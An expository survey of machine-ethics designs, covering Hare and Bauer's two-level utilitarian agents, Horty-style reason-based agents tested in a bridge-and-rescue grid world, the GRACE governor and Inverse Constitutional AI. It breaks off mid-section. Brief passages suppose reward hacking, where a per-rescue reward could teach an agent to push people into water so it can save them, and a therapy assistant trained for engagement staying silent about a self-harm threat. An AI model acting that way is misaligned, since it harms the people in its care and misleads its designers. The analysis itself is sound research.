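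Finding a rule that fits the verdicts also proves little, because any finite set of consistent verdicts fits some rule, even if that rule is just a long list of the cases joined by "or". Both sides in the philosophical debate generally agree that such a list is not a moral principle, because it is full of irrelevant details and explains nothing. A rule that is true only because of what its words mean does not count either. *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* gives the example "murder is always wrong", which is trivially true if "murder" means wrongful killing.

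Tracking how a learned rule changes as cases accumulate would be more informative. If a rule for one narrow kind of dilemma stopped changing after a few dozen verdicts and then gave the right answers in hundreds of new cases, that would support generalism about that domain. If the ethicist had to keep adding clauses and splitting features to fit new verdicts, that would favor Holton's kind of particularism. GenEth's six driving cases and Blass and Forbus's eight dilemmas are far too few to show either trend. Delphi's collection is large enough, but its verdicts come from many people, so an apparent exception to a rule might only reflect a disagreement between two of them.

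## The two-level utilitarian agent: rules chosen by their consequences

GenEth, SIROCCO and Delphi take their verdicts from people. A utilitarian program like JEREMY instead calculates its verdicts from estimated consequences, but doing this for every decision is slow and easy to get wrong. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that people should make most decisions by simple rules, and should use utilitarian reasoning mainly to choose the rules. William Bauer, also a philosopher, has proposed an artificial agent that works the same way.

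### Hare's two levels

Hare developed the theory most fully in his 1981 book *Moral Thinking*. At the intuitive level, people follow simple, general principles, such as keeping promises, and hold them firmly enough to feel compunction when they break one. At the critical level, a person considers the preferences of everyone affected, gives equal weight to equally strong preferences, and chooses the action that satisfies them best overall. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, gives the example of a driver who wants to park where someone has left a bicycle. The driver should move the bicycle if its owner minds only slightly, and leave it if the owner's wish is stronger than the driver's.

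Critical thinking has two jobs. It decides particular cases when intuitive principles conflict or when none of them fits. It also selects the principles, which Hare judged by their acceptance utility. The best set is the one whose general acceptance in a society would do most for people's interests, considered impartially. One way to write the acceptance utility of a set of rules R is

A(R) = Σ f(c) · u(R(c), c) + g(R).

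Here f(c) is how often a case of type c occurs, and u(R(c), c) is the value of doing what the rules require in that case. The last term, g(R), stands for the effects of people knowing and accepting the rules. For instance, if doctors accepted a rule that allowed comforting lies, patients would stop believing good news, even when it was true.

Hare thought people should keep critical thinking out of most everyday decisions because they rarely have the time or information to do it well, and because they are tempted to "cook" the result in their own favour. He still held that the right action, strictly speaking, is the one a perfect critical thinker would choose, and that following good rules gives people their best chance of doing it.

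This is a two-level architecture like GenEth's, except that Hare's critical level also selects behaviour itself when the principles fail.

### Bauer's artificial agent

Bauer's agent has a store of established moral rules, some general and some for particular domains, and a utility calculator. It would work in three steps:

1. If the rules settle what to do, the agent does it.
2. If the rules conflict or give no answer, and the agent has enough time and information, the calculator finds the action with the best consequences.
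3. The agent uses the result to build a new rule for future cases.

Bauer's two-level utilitarian agent is a proposal, not a running system. Bauer leaves some design decisions to software engineers, such as whether neural networks should help find new rules.

In an earlier paper, *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, Lucas and Comstock (2015) argue that a machine may eventually have a single duty, to bring about a satisfactory level of expected welfare. Their machine would reverse the order, calculating when it could and falling back on rules when it lacked time or information. They suspect that the hardware and software for a mature version do not exist yet.

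Bauer presents his agent as an alternative to one that Don Howard and Ioan Muntean based on Aristotle's theory of virtue. Their agent would gradually acquire dispositions to behave well by learning from examples of good conduct, and would rely little on rules. Bauer replies that a disposition is like a rule for taking a certain action in response to a certain stimulus under certain conditions. He concludes that a large enough set of rules could give a machine something like a character, and that the calculator would add an explicit standard for extending it.

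McDonough's objections to Hare also apply to this reply. A principle of courage or friendship does not specify what counts as fulfilling it in a given situation, or how far to go. If a virtue consists largely in judging such things well, a list of stimuli and responses leaves out most of it.

### Two rules for a medicine robot

Suppose a care home needs a rule for a robot that brings patients their medicine. When a patient refuses it, the robot can report this to a nurse or say nothing. In the table, saying nothing counts as zero, and all the numbers are invented.

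| Case | Refusals per 100 | Value of reporting one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin pill: the patient is tired of taking pills | 60 | −1 | −60 |
| Vitamin pill: the patient suddenly cannot swallow, a possible sign of a stroke | 2 | +40 | +80 |
| Heart drug: the patient has forgotten what it is for | 20 | +10 | +200 |
| Heart drug: the patient has already had today's dose | 18 | −1 | −18 |

The rule "report every refusal" scores 202, and "report only refusals of heart drugs" scores 182. But patients will learn which rule the robot follows. Suppose that under the first rule, some patients hide their pills instead of refusing them, which lowers the score by 50. Fewer patients do this under the second rule, so its score falls by 10. The scores are now 152 and 172, so the care home adopts the second rule.

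A patient who suddenly cannot swallow refuses her vitamin pill. The robot follows its rule and says nothing, which is worth 0, when reporting the refusal would have been worth 40. Bauer's agent would make the same mistake. Its rule gives a clear answer and conflicts with no other, so the calculator never runs. Lucas and Comstock's machine would report the refusal if it had time to calculate and knew that she could not swallow. This is a difficulty for Bauer because an agent can recognise an exception to a good rule only by doing some of the work the rule was meant to save.

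The care home could add the exception to the rule, so that the robot reports refusals of heart drugs and any refusal by a patient who cannot swallow. If the loss from hidden pills stayed at 10, this rule would score 252. Hare resisted such additions because rules with many exceptions soon become impossible to learn and useless as guides. A machine can store thousands of exceptions, so this reason for simplicity is much weaker for Bauer's agent than for a person. It still matters because nurses and patients need to know what the robot will do.

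### How often rules conflict

Hare expected people to need critical thinking only rarely. McDonough argues that they would need it very often. In one of Hare's own examples, an old friend visits unexpectedly for the day and wants to see the town, but you have promised your family a picnic. If such an ordinary day produces a conflict of principles, people will often have to think critically. McDonough adds that people often face situations for which they have no ready-made rule.

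Adding rules fills these gaps but makes conflicts more likely. If a robot has 20 rules and each applies, independently of the others, in one situation out of ten, then no rule applies in about 12% of situations, and two or more apply in about 61%. With 40 rules, the figures are about 1.5% and 92%. These numbers are invented too, and rules that apply together conflict only if they require different actions. Still, a designer cannot assume that a longer list of rules will reduce the calculator's work.

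In reply, Hare allowed that in very simple cases people may just "feel sure" which principle matters more, without any critical thinking. He also said that his principles could include loosely specified ones, such as being nice to one's friends. McDonough answers that a loose principle takes a lot of judgement to apply, so it no longer works as a simple habit. The problem is worse for a machine, since "be nice" gives a program no condition to test.

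Bauer can reply, as Hare could not, that his agent can save the result each time it resolves a conflict, so the calculator should be needed less often as the store grows, if similar conflicts recur. The agent would have to decide how general to make each new rule. "On a day exactly like this one, show your friend the town" will never apply again, while "friends come before promises" is far too broad. A learner like GenEth could generalise from the calculator's verdicts as it does from an ethicist's, but it could also return true in both directions for conflicts that its cases do not cover.

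When rules conflict, some of the most dangerous decisions also go to the calculator. Suppose a hospital could save two patients by killing a third person for his heart and kidneys. A rule against killing conflicts with a rule to save lives, and a simple count of lives favours the killing. Hare replied that nobody in a real hospital could be sure enough of the facts, including that the killing would stay secret, so people should keep to the rule against it. Bauer's requirement of sufficient information could keep the calculator off if the designers set it high enough, but the agent would then have no way to choose between the two rules. Ranking the rule against killing first would solve the problem, though the answer would then come from the ranking and not from the consequences.

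McDonough's harshest charge is about the theory's effect on a person's character. Hare discusses a man who escapes from a burning aircraft and can go back for either his son or a surgeon who would save many lives. A good upbringing will make him save his son, even if critical thinking supports saving the surgeon. McDonough calls this result "schizophrenic", because the man has to live by loyalties that are only useful fictions under his own theory. The charge has little force against Bauer, because a robot has no such loyalties.

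Brad Hooker, a defender of rule-consequentialism (and not the Hooker of Hooker and Kim), argues that the public would lose confidence in a system of rules if a utilitarian calculation settled every conflict between the rules. Bauer first replied that confidence does not matter for machines. He later suggested that the calculator might increase confidence by resolving conflicts definitively. The first reply overlooks the people who live with the machine. In the care home, the patients' reaction to the robot decided between the two rules.

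### The price of a good rule

Following a stored rule saves computation. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, simulated agents in a world of ten situations. Each possible action had a consequence value between −40 and +40, which the agents did not know at first. One agent tried every action, recorded the values, and compared them each time it had to decide. Another also tried every action but saved the best one for each situation as a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y". Both reached the best possible values, but the agent with rules used a twentieth as many computing steps.

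This agent is the closest thing to a running version of Bauer's idea, but each of its rules covers a single situation, so it ends up with a list of ten answers rather than a principle. It also has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad. Stenseke and Balkenius recommend this kind of exploration only where no action has a devastating consequence, which rules out most of medicine.

Choosing general rules by their consequences is much harder. In *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) describes Benthamizer, a fictional utilitarian robot whose long calculations make it useless in emergencies. Upgrading it to a two-step method with rules makes it faster and better at explaining itself, but it sometimes misses better outcomes that its old method would have found. The thesis includes a detailed analysis of such trade-offs, first released as *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke,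 2023). The analysis studies how the number of steps in a moral decision grows with the size of the problem.

If an agent must choose one of n actions and can look up the value of each, it needs about n steps. If it can also combine actions, and the value of a combination is not the sum of the values of its actions, it has to compare 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, or more if the order of the actions matters. With four actions, that is 15 combinations, or 64 ordered ones. With 30 actions, there are more than a billion, and checking one per second would take 34 years.

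Sets of rules raise the same problem because of the term g(R). Without it, a designer could pick the best action for each type of case separately. The eldercare robot has six actions and at most 1,024 combinations of perceptions, so this would take at most 6,144 scores. But people react to the robot's behaviour as a whole, so the designer has to compare complete sets of rules, and there are up to 6¹⁰²⁴ ways of assigning an action to every combination, a number with 797 digits. The term g(R) makes Hare's test more than a sum of separate verdicts, but it also makes an exact search infeasible unless it has some simple structure, for example if it depended only on how often the robot reports patients.

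The agent must also predict the consequences it compares. A common tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events make others more or less likely. Calculating exact probabilities in these networks is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for every network, and even good approximations are hard to compute in general. The calculation is easy for simple networks, such as a single chain of causes, but a designer who assumes a simple network may get the causes wrong.

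Stenseke concludes that rules are fast to apply, but someone must first do the reasoning or learning that produces them, or supply the moral knowledge behind them. The alternative is to trust a rule because it has worked before, which he calls "optimistic conservatism".

Hare could accept most of this. He reserved critical thinking for a "cool hour", when slow calculation does no harm, and he expected people only to approximate the ideal set of principles, with help from their ancestors' critical thinking. Bauer's agent likewise starts with established rules and adds to them, so it never has to search through every possible set. Lucas and Comstock require even less, only a satisfactory action, one that makes some people happier and nobody unhappy. But in a real dilemma, every option may make someone unhappy, and then no action is satisfactory.

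With these replies, the designers avoid an impossible search, but they can claim only that their rules scored higher than the others they compared, not that they are the best. The care home compared two rules and chose the one that scored 172. It would not have found the rule that scored 252 unless someone had thought to test it.

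## Reason-based agents: a moral module corrected case by case

In the care-home example, someone had to anticipate the patient who could not swallow. People can also find such exceptions while the machine is in use, by objecting whenever it gets something wrong. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, propose an agent that learns its moral rules from such objections. Unlike the eldercare robot's principle, this agent's rules can change after any decision.

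The agent has two main levels. A moral module holds a reason theory, which is a set of rules from facts to required types of action, with a priority order among them. Below it, a task module selects behaviour to achieve an ordinary goal, such as delivering a parcel. The moral module applies its rules to the current situation and passes the resulting duties to the task module, which never receives the reason theory itself.

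Baum and colleagues require the agent to act on good reasons rather than to do what is morally right, because people disagree about what is right. They leave it to a person or group, the moral judge, to say which reasons are good. In their view, this approach avoids committing the machine to an ethical theory, whereas a program that maximises a score for good outcomes is committed to some form of consequentialism.

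### Reasons as default rules

The moral module uses a logic that the philosopher John Horty set out in his 2012 book *Reasons as Defaults*. A default rule X → Y means that the fact X is a reason to do Y. The rule works like one of Ross's prima facie duties. The fact either holds or does not, with no scores or degrees.

Horty's default theories have three parts: a set of facts W, a set of default rules D, and a priority order <, where δ₁ < δ₂ means that rule δ₂ takes priority over rule δ₁. To find out what an agent should do, one considers the sets of rules it might act on, which Horty calls scenarios. Given a scenario S, a rule is

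- triggered if the facts, together with the conclusions of the rules in S, imply its premise;
- conflicted if the facts, together with those conclusions, imply that its own conclusion is false;
- defeated if some triggered rule has higher priority, and that rule's conclusion, together with the facts, implies that this rule's conclusion is false;
- binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

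A scenario is proper if the rules in it are exactly the binding ones, that is, if S = Binding(S). An agent that acts on a proper scenario follows every rule that binds it and no others.

### The parcel and the bridge

In Baum and colleagues' example, an agent in a small grid world has to carry a parcel across a river as fast as it can. The only crossing is a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they eventually drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent steps onto a bridge square where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water.

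The finished reason theory has two rules. Under the bridge rule, the agent should wait if a person is on the bridge. Under the rescue rule, which has priority, the agent should rescue a person who is drowning.

In the hard case, someone is drowning on the far side while someone else stands on the bridge. The module detects the conflict by comparing the next steps each duty allows. Rescuing requires the agent to move south now, and waiting rules that out, so no step satisfies both duties. The module therefore records as a fact that the agent cannot both wait and rescue. With two rules, it has four scenarios to check.

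| Scenario | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | Both | Neither | Bridge | Rescue | No |
| Bridge rule only | Both | Rescue | Bridge | Neither | No |
| Rescue rule only | Both | Bridge | Bridge | Rescue | Yes |
| Both rules | Both | Both | Bridge | Neither | No |

Only the third scenario is proper, so the agent should go to the rescue, even though it will push someone in on the way. The same method determines what the agent should do for every other combination of facts.

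| Person on bridge | Person drowning | Can the agent do both? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | – | No duty; deliver the parcel |
| Yes | No | – | Wait |
| No | Yes | – | Rescue |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Wait and rescue |
| Yes | Yes | No, and rescue has priority | Rescue |
| Yes | Yes | No, and neither has priority | Wait or rescue |

In the last row, nothing defeats the bridge rule, so "bridge rule only" and "rescue rule only" are both proper. Horty offers two readings of such a result. On the conflict account, the agent has both duties and will fail in one, while on the disjunctive account its only duty is to do one or the other. Baum and colleagues adopt the disjunctive account, though their printed definitions seem to swap the two. Their agent picks a proper scenario at random. If it picks waiting, the task module may stay still, pull someone out of the water, or move in any direction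 except south.

### Learning from objections

The agent starts with no rules. When it does something wrong, the judge states what it should have done and which fact was the reason. The module then adds the rule from that fact to that action, unless it already has that rule, and ranks it above every rule in the scenario the agent acted on. The table follows an agent through four situations.

| Situation | What the agent does | Judge's objection | Change |
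|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is drowning, and the bridge is clear | Delivers the parcel | It should have rescued, because a person was drowning | Adds the rescue rule |
| Someone is on the bridge | Walks on and pushes them in | It should have waited, because a person was on the bridge | Adds the bridge rule |
| Both, and the duties conflict | Waits, by random choice | It should have rescued, because a person was drowning | Ranks rescue above the bridge rule |
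| The same conflict again | Rescues | None | None |

Baum and colleagues credit this procedure to *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning*, a 2022 paper by Ilaria Canavotto and Horty on building up priorities one decided case at a time. Horty is also part of a project that, according to the Viennese research fund WWTF, aims to derive complex norms from simple decisions, much as people argue from earlier cases.

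The judge's task is easier than that of GenEth's ethicist, who has to score each action on each duty, because people are used to telling someone what they should have done and why. But a single objection has a very wide effect. After the third situation, the agent will put rescue first in every conflict between the two rules, whether one person is on the bridge or ten. GenEth would have recorded how much was at stake on each side and drawn a bound somewhere between the cases.

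The agent also learns a priority only by getting it wrong. If it had happened to choose rescue in the third situation, the judge would not have corrected it, and the agent would have chosen at random again the next time. It has to leave someone to drown before it learns not to. That is harmless in a simulation, but a real agent would need some rules and priorities from the start.

### When objections imply opposite priorities

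Suppose one judge has taught the agent to put rescue first. In the next conflict it goes to the rescue and pushes someone on the bridge into the water, and a second judge objects that it should have waited. The module now ranks the bridge rule above the rescue rule but keeps the earlier ranking. Each rule defeats the other, so neither is binding and the only proper scenario is the empty one. The judges agreed that both duties mattered and disagreed only about which came first, but the agent now has no duty at all. It carries on with its delivery, even if that means pushing one person into the water and leaving the other to drown.

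More objections cannot fix this, because the update ranks the judge's rule above the rules the agent acted on, and in this case the agent acted on no rules.

Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work. They planned to use a programmed judge that never contradicts itself in their first implementation, but as they describe the update, even a consistent judge can lead the module to adopt contradictory priorities. Suppose the agent knows only the bridge rule and is waiting at the bridge at night with its motor roaring. The judge says it should have been quiet because people were asleep. The module adds a rule about quiet and ranks it above the bridge rule, although the agent could have waited quietly. On a later night, only a noisy emergency stop would keep the agent from hitting someone on the bridge, so it stays quiet and hits them. The judge objects, the module adds the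 opposite priority, and neither rule then binds the agent when the two conflict.

Two changes would prevent this. The module could rank a new rule only above rules that conflicted with it in the case at hand. It could also reject any priority that would create a cycle, and show the judge the earlier case instead. GenEth does something similar when two verdicts contradict each other. The second judge at the bridge may have noticed that the drowning person was a strong swimmer who could have held on. If so, both verdicts could be right, and the problem would be that the reason theory has no way to record the difference.

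Another limitation of a priority order is that reasons cannot add up. Any single higher-ranked rule defeats a lower one, so two lower-ranked reasons can never jointly outweigh a higher one. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) instead uses numerical weights, which it estimates with general search methods like the genetic algorithm that set METHAD's weights. Numerical weights allow several small reasons to outweigh a large one, but they are harder to teach by objection, since "you should have rescued her" doesn't indicate how much more the reason to rescue her should have weighed.

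### Dargasz's experiments

Dargasz (2025) built and tested the agent in a master's thesis at Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. The agent has three neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results. One network delivers the parcel, one rescues people, and one predicts which moves would push someone off the bridge.

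Dargasz treats rescue as a goal, so when the rescue rule is binding, the rescue network takes control. Not pushing people is a constraint, so when only the bridge rule is binding, the delivery network stays in control but cannot make a move that the third network classifies as dangerous. The agent may therefore step onto an occupied bridge as long as it doesn't push anyone.

The judge was a program containing the two rules, with rescue ranked first. After 100 episodes of feedback, the agent had learned both rules and their ranking. This confirms that the update works as intended, but the agent recovered a theory Dargasz had written by hand. The thesis includes no tests with human judges.

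For comparison, Dargasz trained a second agent by multi-objective reinforcement learning, which gives separate rewards for separate aims. Following a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, the agent maximises

delivery reward + w × (reward for rescues − penalty for pushing people in).

The method finds the smallest weight w at which the best strategy overall is also the best one morally. In the original bridge world, w was about 3.5. The most demanding situation arose when the agent was one step from delivering its parcel and had to turn back to save someone.

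The table gives results over 1,000 test episodes. In the two "moved" tests, each agent trained in one version of the world and then acted in another without retraining.

| World | Agent | Deliveries | Episodes with someone in the water | Rescues | Pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bridge | Reason-based | 1,000 | 631 | 631 | 44 |
| Original bridge | Multi-objective | 1,000 | 874 | 874 | 0 |
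| Place where people fall in moved | Reason-based | 1,000 | 396 | 99 | 0 |
| Place where people fall in moved | Multi-objective | 1,000 | 791 | 61 | 7 |
| Person blocking one bridge moved to the other | Reason-based | 1,000 | – | – | 438 |
| Person blocking one bridge moved to the other | Multi-objective | 477 | – | – | 195 |
| Larger map with three bridges | Reason-based | 1,000 | 577 | 568 | 40 |

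The multi-objective agent did better on the original bridge. It saved everyone and pushed nobody in, because it had learned that a drowning person could survive one more step while the bridge cleared. The reason-based agent pushed someone in 44 times, the same as the number of conflicts it detected. The difference in rescues matters less, because the multi-objective agent had learned where people fell in and waited there, while the reason-based agent often finished its delivery before anyone fell.

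Dargasz argues that the multi-objective agent had overfitted, learning accidental details of one simulation that would not help it elsewhere. This is convincing for the agent's waiting at the spot where people fall in, but less so for its letting the bridge clear, which a careful person would also do if there seemed to be time.

Dargasz also tested the reason-based agent in an environment with random outcomes, starting every episode in the hard case. A collision had a 50% chance of pushing the person into the water, and someone in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step. The agent always went straight to the rescue. In 1,000 episodes, it succeeded 761 times and pushed someone into the water 456 times. When the chance of drowning rose to 30% per step, it succeeded 413 times and pushed someone in 450 times.

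Dargasz counts this as successful generalisation, since the agent kept to its priority and the judge did not know the probabilities. But the moral module has no access to probabilities, so it could not have done anything else. If waiting one step would have cleared the bridge, as in the original world, then waiting at the 10% rate would have reduced the rescues from 761 to about 685 and avoided some 456 pushes. A judge who had watched a few hundred episodes might well have changed the priority. Dargasz accepts that ignoring likely outcomes is a serious limitation. Its one advantage is that a small change in the odds, say from 10% to 11%, can never make the agent suddenly reverse its priorities, as it might with an agent that maximises a total. Dargasz could not run the comparison, because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method works only in worlds without chance.

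The "moved" tests show the advantages and limits of separate modules. When people began to fall in somewhere else, Dargasz had to retrain only the rescue network, while the multi-objective agent needed a new weight and complete retraining. When the person blocking one bridge moved to the other, the reason-based agent pushed someone in 438 times without detecting a conflict. Its rules were still correct, but the network that predicted dangerous moves had learned the person's old position. Retraining that network alone ended the pushes but cut deliveries to 586, because the delivery network kept directing the agent to the blocked bridge. The agent delivered every parcel safely only after Dargasz retrained both networks.

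On the larger map, the reason-based agent still did well, while the search for the weight w ran past its two-hour limit. The timeout is evidence against this method of finding w more than against multi-objective learning in general.

### What the judge means by a rescue

A judge and an agent can agree on every rule and still disagree about behaviour. Dargasz's judge expected the agent to stay off the bridge whenever someone was on it, and to save whoever had fallen in first. The agent's networks had learned only to avoid pushing people and to get everyone out of the water as fast as possible, so the agent saved the nearest person first. The judge therefore objected to actions that came from correct reasoning. The agent had to disregard those objections because changing its rules would not have helped.

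The rewards that define a rescue are also easy to get wrong. Dargasz rewarded the rescue network only when nobody was left in the water. A reward for each person saved would probably have trained it to push people into the water so that it could pull them out, and no rule in the reason theory would have revealed the cause.

Some of the 44 pushes may come from the wording of the rescue duty, which was to save people as quickly as possible. Any delay violated it, even a harmless one. Dargasz suggests adding a separate duty to save people before they drown, and ranking the three duties in this order:

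1. save a drowning person before they drown;
2. do not push anyone off the bridge;
3. get people out of the water as quickly as possible.

If there is time to wait, the first two duties are compatible and together override the third, so the agent waits and then rescues the person. If there is no time, the first duty overrides the second. If someone is stuck in the water but not in danger, the agent still helps because of the third duty. These duties give sensible answers in all three situations without any new logic, but the agent has to estimate how long a person can stay afloat.

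Dargasz's other suggestion uses rules that set the priorities of other rules, which Horty's logic also allows. One such rule could rank the bridge rule first whenever a safe action leaves a good enough chance of rescue, and another could rank the rescue rule first otherwise. (The printed formulas reverse these rankings.) Dargasz thinks the judge should decide what chance is good enough, since that is a moral decision, but leaves open how a judge could teach the agent this threshold by objecting to particular cases.

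### GRACE: a therapy assistant with a moral module

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) extend the design to almost any kind of agent, including language models. They object to training a single network to be both useful and ethical, because nobody can tell which considerations led to an action or challenge one without retraining the whole network. GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt) puts the moral rules in a separate module that people can read and correct. A third module, the guard, blocks any proposed action that does not fit a permitted type.

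Their example is an imaginary therapy assistant built on a language model. Its rules contain a variable, so that one rule can cover many facts:

- privacy rule: if information X is private, protect X;
- wish rule: if the patient expresses a wish X, follow X.

A depressed patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The wish rule has priority, but the message contains no wish. The privacy rule applies because his location is private. The only permitted type of action is to protect his location, which prevents the assistant from sending help, so it does nothing. An adviser, who has the same role as the judge at the bridge, objects that the assistant should have reported the danger because harm was foreseeable. The module adds a harm rule (if harm X is foreseeable, report X) and ranks it above the privacy rule.

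The patient then sends the same message and adds a request not to intervene. All three rules now apply. The harm rule defeats the privacy rule, but it also conflicts with the wish rule, and nobody has ranked one above the other. The module therefore permits either reporting the danger or respecting the patient's wish.

In the 2024 design, the agent would have chosen between them at random. In GRACE, the task module chooses, and in Jahn and colleagues' account it calls for help because that best serves its goal of providing good therapy. A module meant only to pursue goals is therefore making a moral decision. Jahn and colleagues see this as an advantage because a language model can estimate how serious the threat is and whether an intervention would work, which the rules cannot do. But the decision then depends on the goal. If the company had trained the assistant to keep patients using the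 service, the assistant might have a reason to stay silent, since a reported patient may not come back. The moral module could also show only that both options were allowed, not why one was chosen.

Oddly, Horty's definitions also let a triggered rule defeat another even if the agent does not act on the first. If the assistant decides to respect the patient's wish, the harm rule still defeats the privacy rule, so the assistant has no remaining duty to protect his location. Jahn and colleagues' own list of permitted actions does not mention privacy.

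The adviser could settle the conflict by ranking the harm rule above the wish rule, but only by objecting after the assistant had respected such a wish. The new priority would also be too broad, because the harm rule does not distinguish degrees of harm. The assistant would treat a patient who planned to skip a meal and asked it to tell nobody the same way as one who planned to kill himself. EthEl, the medication reminder, avoided this problem because its overseer rated the possible harm.

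Jahn and colleagues use the therapy assistant to illustrate the design and report no measurements of it. They cite two software prototypes that Dargasz released in January 2026, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. They are developing a full version and plan to measure how much the moral module slows an agent down or makes it worse at its task, how reliably the agent keeps to its rules, and how well it takes advice from real people.

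The assistant could also refer an unresolved conflict to the adviser before acting, which would let the module learn a priority without anyone being harmed first. If a patient is already on his way to the park, there may not be time to consult the adviser. For such cases, the designers would need to choose a default in advance, such as always reporting a threat to life.

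## Inverse Constitutional AI: written principles from pairs of answers

GRACE's adviser states what the assistant should have done and why, but the judgements that companies use to train language models rarely come with reasons. People read two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and a dataset may contain thousands of these choices. Each choice is a case in which the two answers are the available actions.

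In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a constitution, which is a list of principles in ordinary language. A language model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit the constitution. The model then uses the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and the developers train it further on those choices.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work in the other direction. They start from people's choices and look for a short list of principles from which a language model can reproduce them. The best constitution c is the one that achieves

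max agreement(pₒ, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n.

Here pₒ stands for the original choices, p_M(c) for the choices model M makes when its instructions include the constitution c, and n for the maximum number of principles. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices match. M is the executor, which turns the constitution into verdicts. Because agreement depends on M, the best constitution for one model may not be the best for another.

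The constitution does not have to fit every verdict. If two people made opposite choices in identical cases, this method, unlike GenEth, would count one choice as an error and continue.

### Guessing and testing

The method has five steps:

1. Generate: a language model sees one pair of answers, with the preferred one marked, and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for each pair.
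2. Cluster: the program converts the principles into text embeddings and groups those with similar meanings.
3. Sample: it picks one principle at random from each group, which removes most duplicates.
4. Test: a language model applies each remaining principle to each pair and votes for the first answer, the second answer or "not relevant".
5. Filter: the program discards principles that don't help to reproduce the choices or that are relevant to less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

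The first step produces only guesses, because many principles could explain any single choice. When Findeis and colleagues left out testing and filtering, agreement fell on every dataset they tried.

A broad, mediocre principle can rank equally with a narrow, accurate one. For example, a principle that is right on 120 pairs and wrong on 80 gets the same score as one that is right on 45 and wrong on 5.

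### Choices with the labels reversed

The first experiments used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced. One dataset had 30 pairs based on three arbitrary rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. A model given the extracted constitution reproduced these choices better than the same model without one.

Real choices were a harder test because the models' choices already matched most people's preferences. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs of answers, each judged by four people, a model with no constitution did about as well as one with an extracted constitution. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the labels, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. They extracted constitutions from 65 reversed pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with 66% of the reversed choices when it had a constitution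 and 27% when it had none. With 324 pairs for extraction and 324 for testing, it agreed with 61% and 34%.

This shows that a short list can shift a model away from its usual preferences. But reversing every choice the model made without a constitution would have scored 73% and 66%, so the extracted lists missed part of a pattern that could be stated in one sentence. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions that worked for GPT-4o, an early sign that results depend on which model applies the constitution.

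Findeis and colleagues also extracted constitutions for groups of people. In PRISM, a collection of conversations on values and controversial topics, people born in one region rated the model Mistral-7B unusually highly, and people born in another rated Llama-2-7b unusually low. The extracted principles suggested that the first group liked concise answers and the second wanted more detail. The two groups had only 30 and 80 pairs, too few to set any aside for testing, so these principles are untested hypotheses.

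### The hot-sauce principle

Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, ran the method and got principles that were far too specific. One was to select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. Later steps can discard such a principle but cannot make it more general, and random sampling may pick it to represent a group of better ones.

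They tried two improved versions. In the first, the prompt asks for more general principles, and the program picks the principle nearest the centre of each group. The second also groups the pairs before generating principles. It looks for pairs whose answers differ in similar ways, whether in content, style or sentiment, and asks the model for principles that explain three such pairs at once.

The table shows the percentage of test choices that a language model reproduced. The unrelated constitution contained principles such as preferring cats to dogs.

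| Test data | Original method | First version | Second version | Unrelated constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rewritten to fit five known principles | 92.00 | 94.00 | 93.00 | 62.50 |
| Pairs with clearly different quality ratings | 71.20 | 73.80 | 76.20 | 46.95 |
| Ordinary pairs from a collection about harmlessness | 60.65 | 60.55 | 60.75 | 56.60 |

The second version gained five points on pairs with clearly different ratings. On the ordinary pairs it gained 0.1 points, or half a pair out of 500, which is possible because Henneking and Beger averaged over both orders of presentation. The last column is more worrying because a constitution about cats and dogs scored only four points below the best extracted one. On these data, most of the agreement therefore came from chance and the model's own preferences.

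### Why a list is not yet a decision rule

Two designers of the original method later helped to examine its weaknesses in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026). The paper divides the work among a discoverer that proposes principles, an annotator that applies each principle to each pair, and an executor that combines the results into a choice. A language model usually does all three jobs, which makes the executor's role easy to overlook.

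Suppose a constitution has four principles, and a user asks how to descale a kettle. Answer A is correct but dry. Answer B is friendly and well laid out but gets one quantity wrong. (The accuracies in the table are invented.)

| Principle | Accuracy on training pairs | Answer it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer factual accuracy | 70% | A |
| Prefer the length the user asked for | 65% | Not applicable |
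| Prefer numbered steps | 62% | B |
| Prefer a friendly tone | 58% | B |

A majority vote selects B. A priority vote, which follows the most accurate principle that applies, selects A. A language model might select either, depending on how dangerous it rates the mistake. All of these results are consistent with the constitution, because it doesn't specify what to do when its principles conflict. A reason theory specifies this in its priority order.

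Clifford and colleagues measured how much the choice of executor matters. They used six language models and three datasets (AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena), with 30 principles in each constitution. They also tested a refined method, ICAI+, which tries each candidate principle on a small sample and discards it early if it rarely applies or is often wrong. If a principle does middling well, ICAI+ shows the discoverer examples where it succeeded and failed, and prompts the discoverer to write a better one. The table gives average percentages on new pairs.

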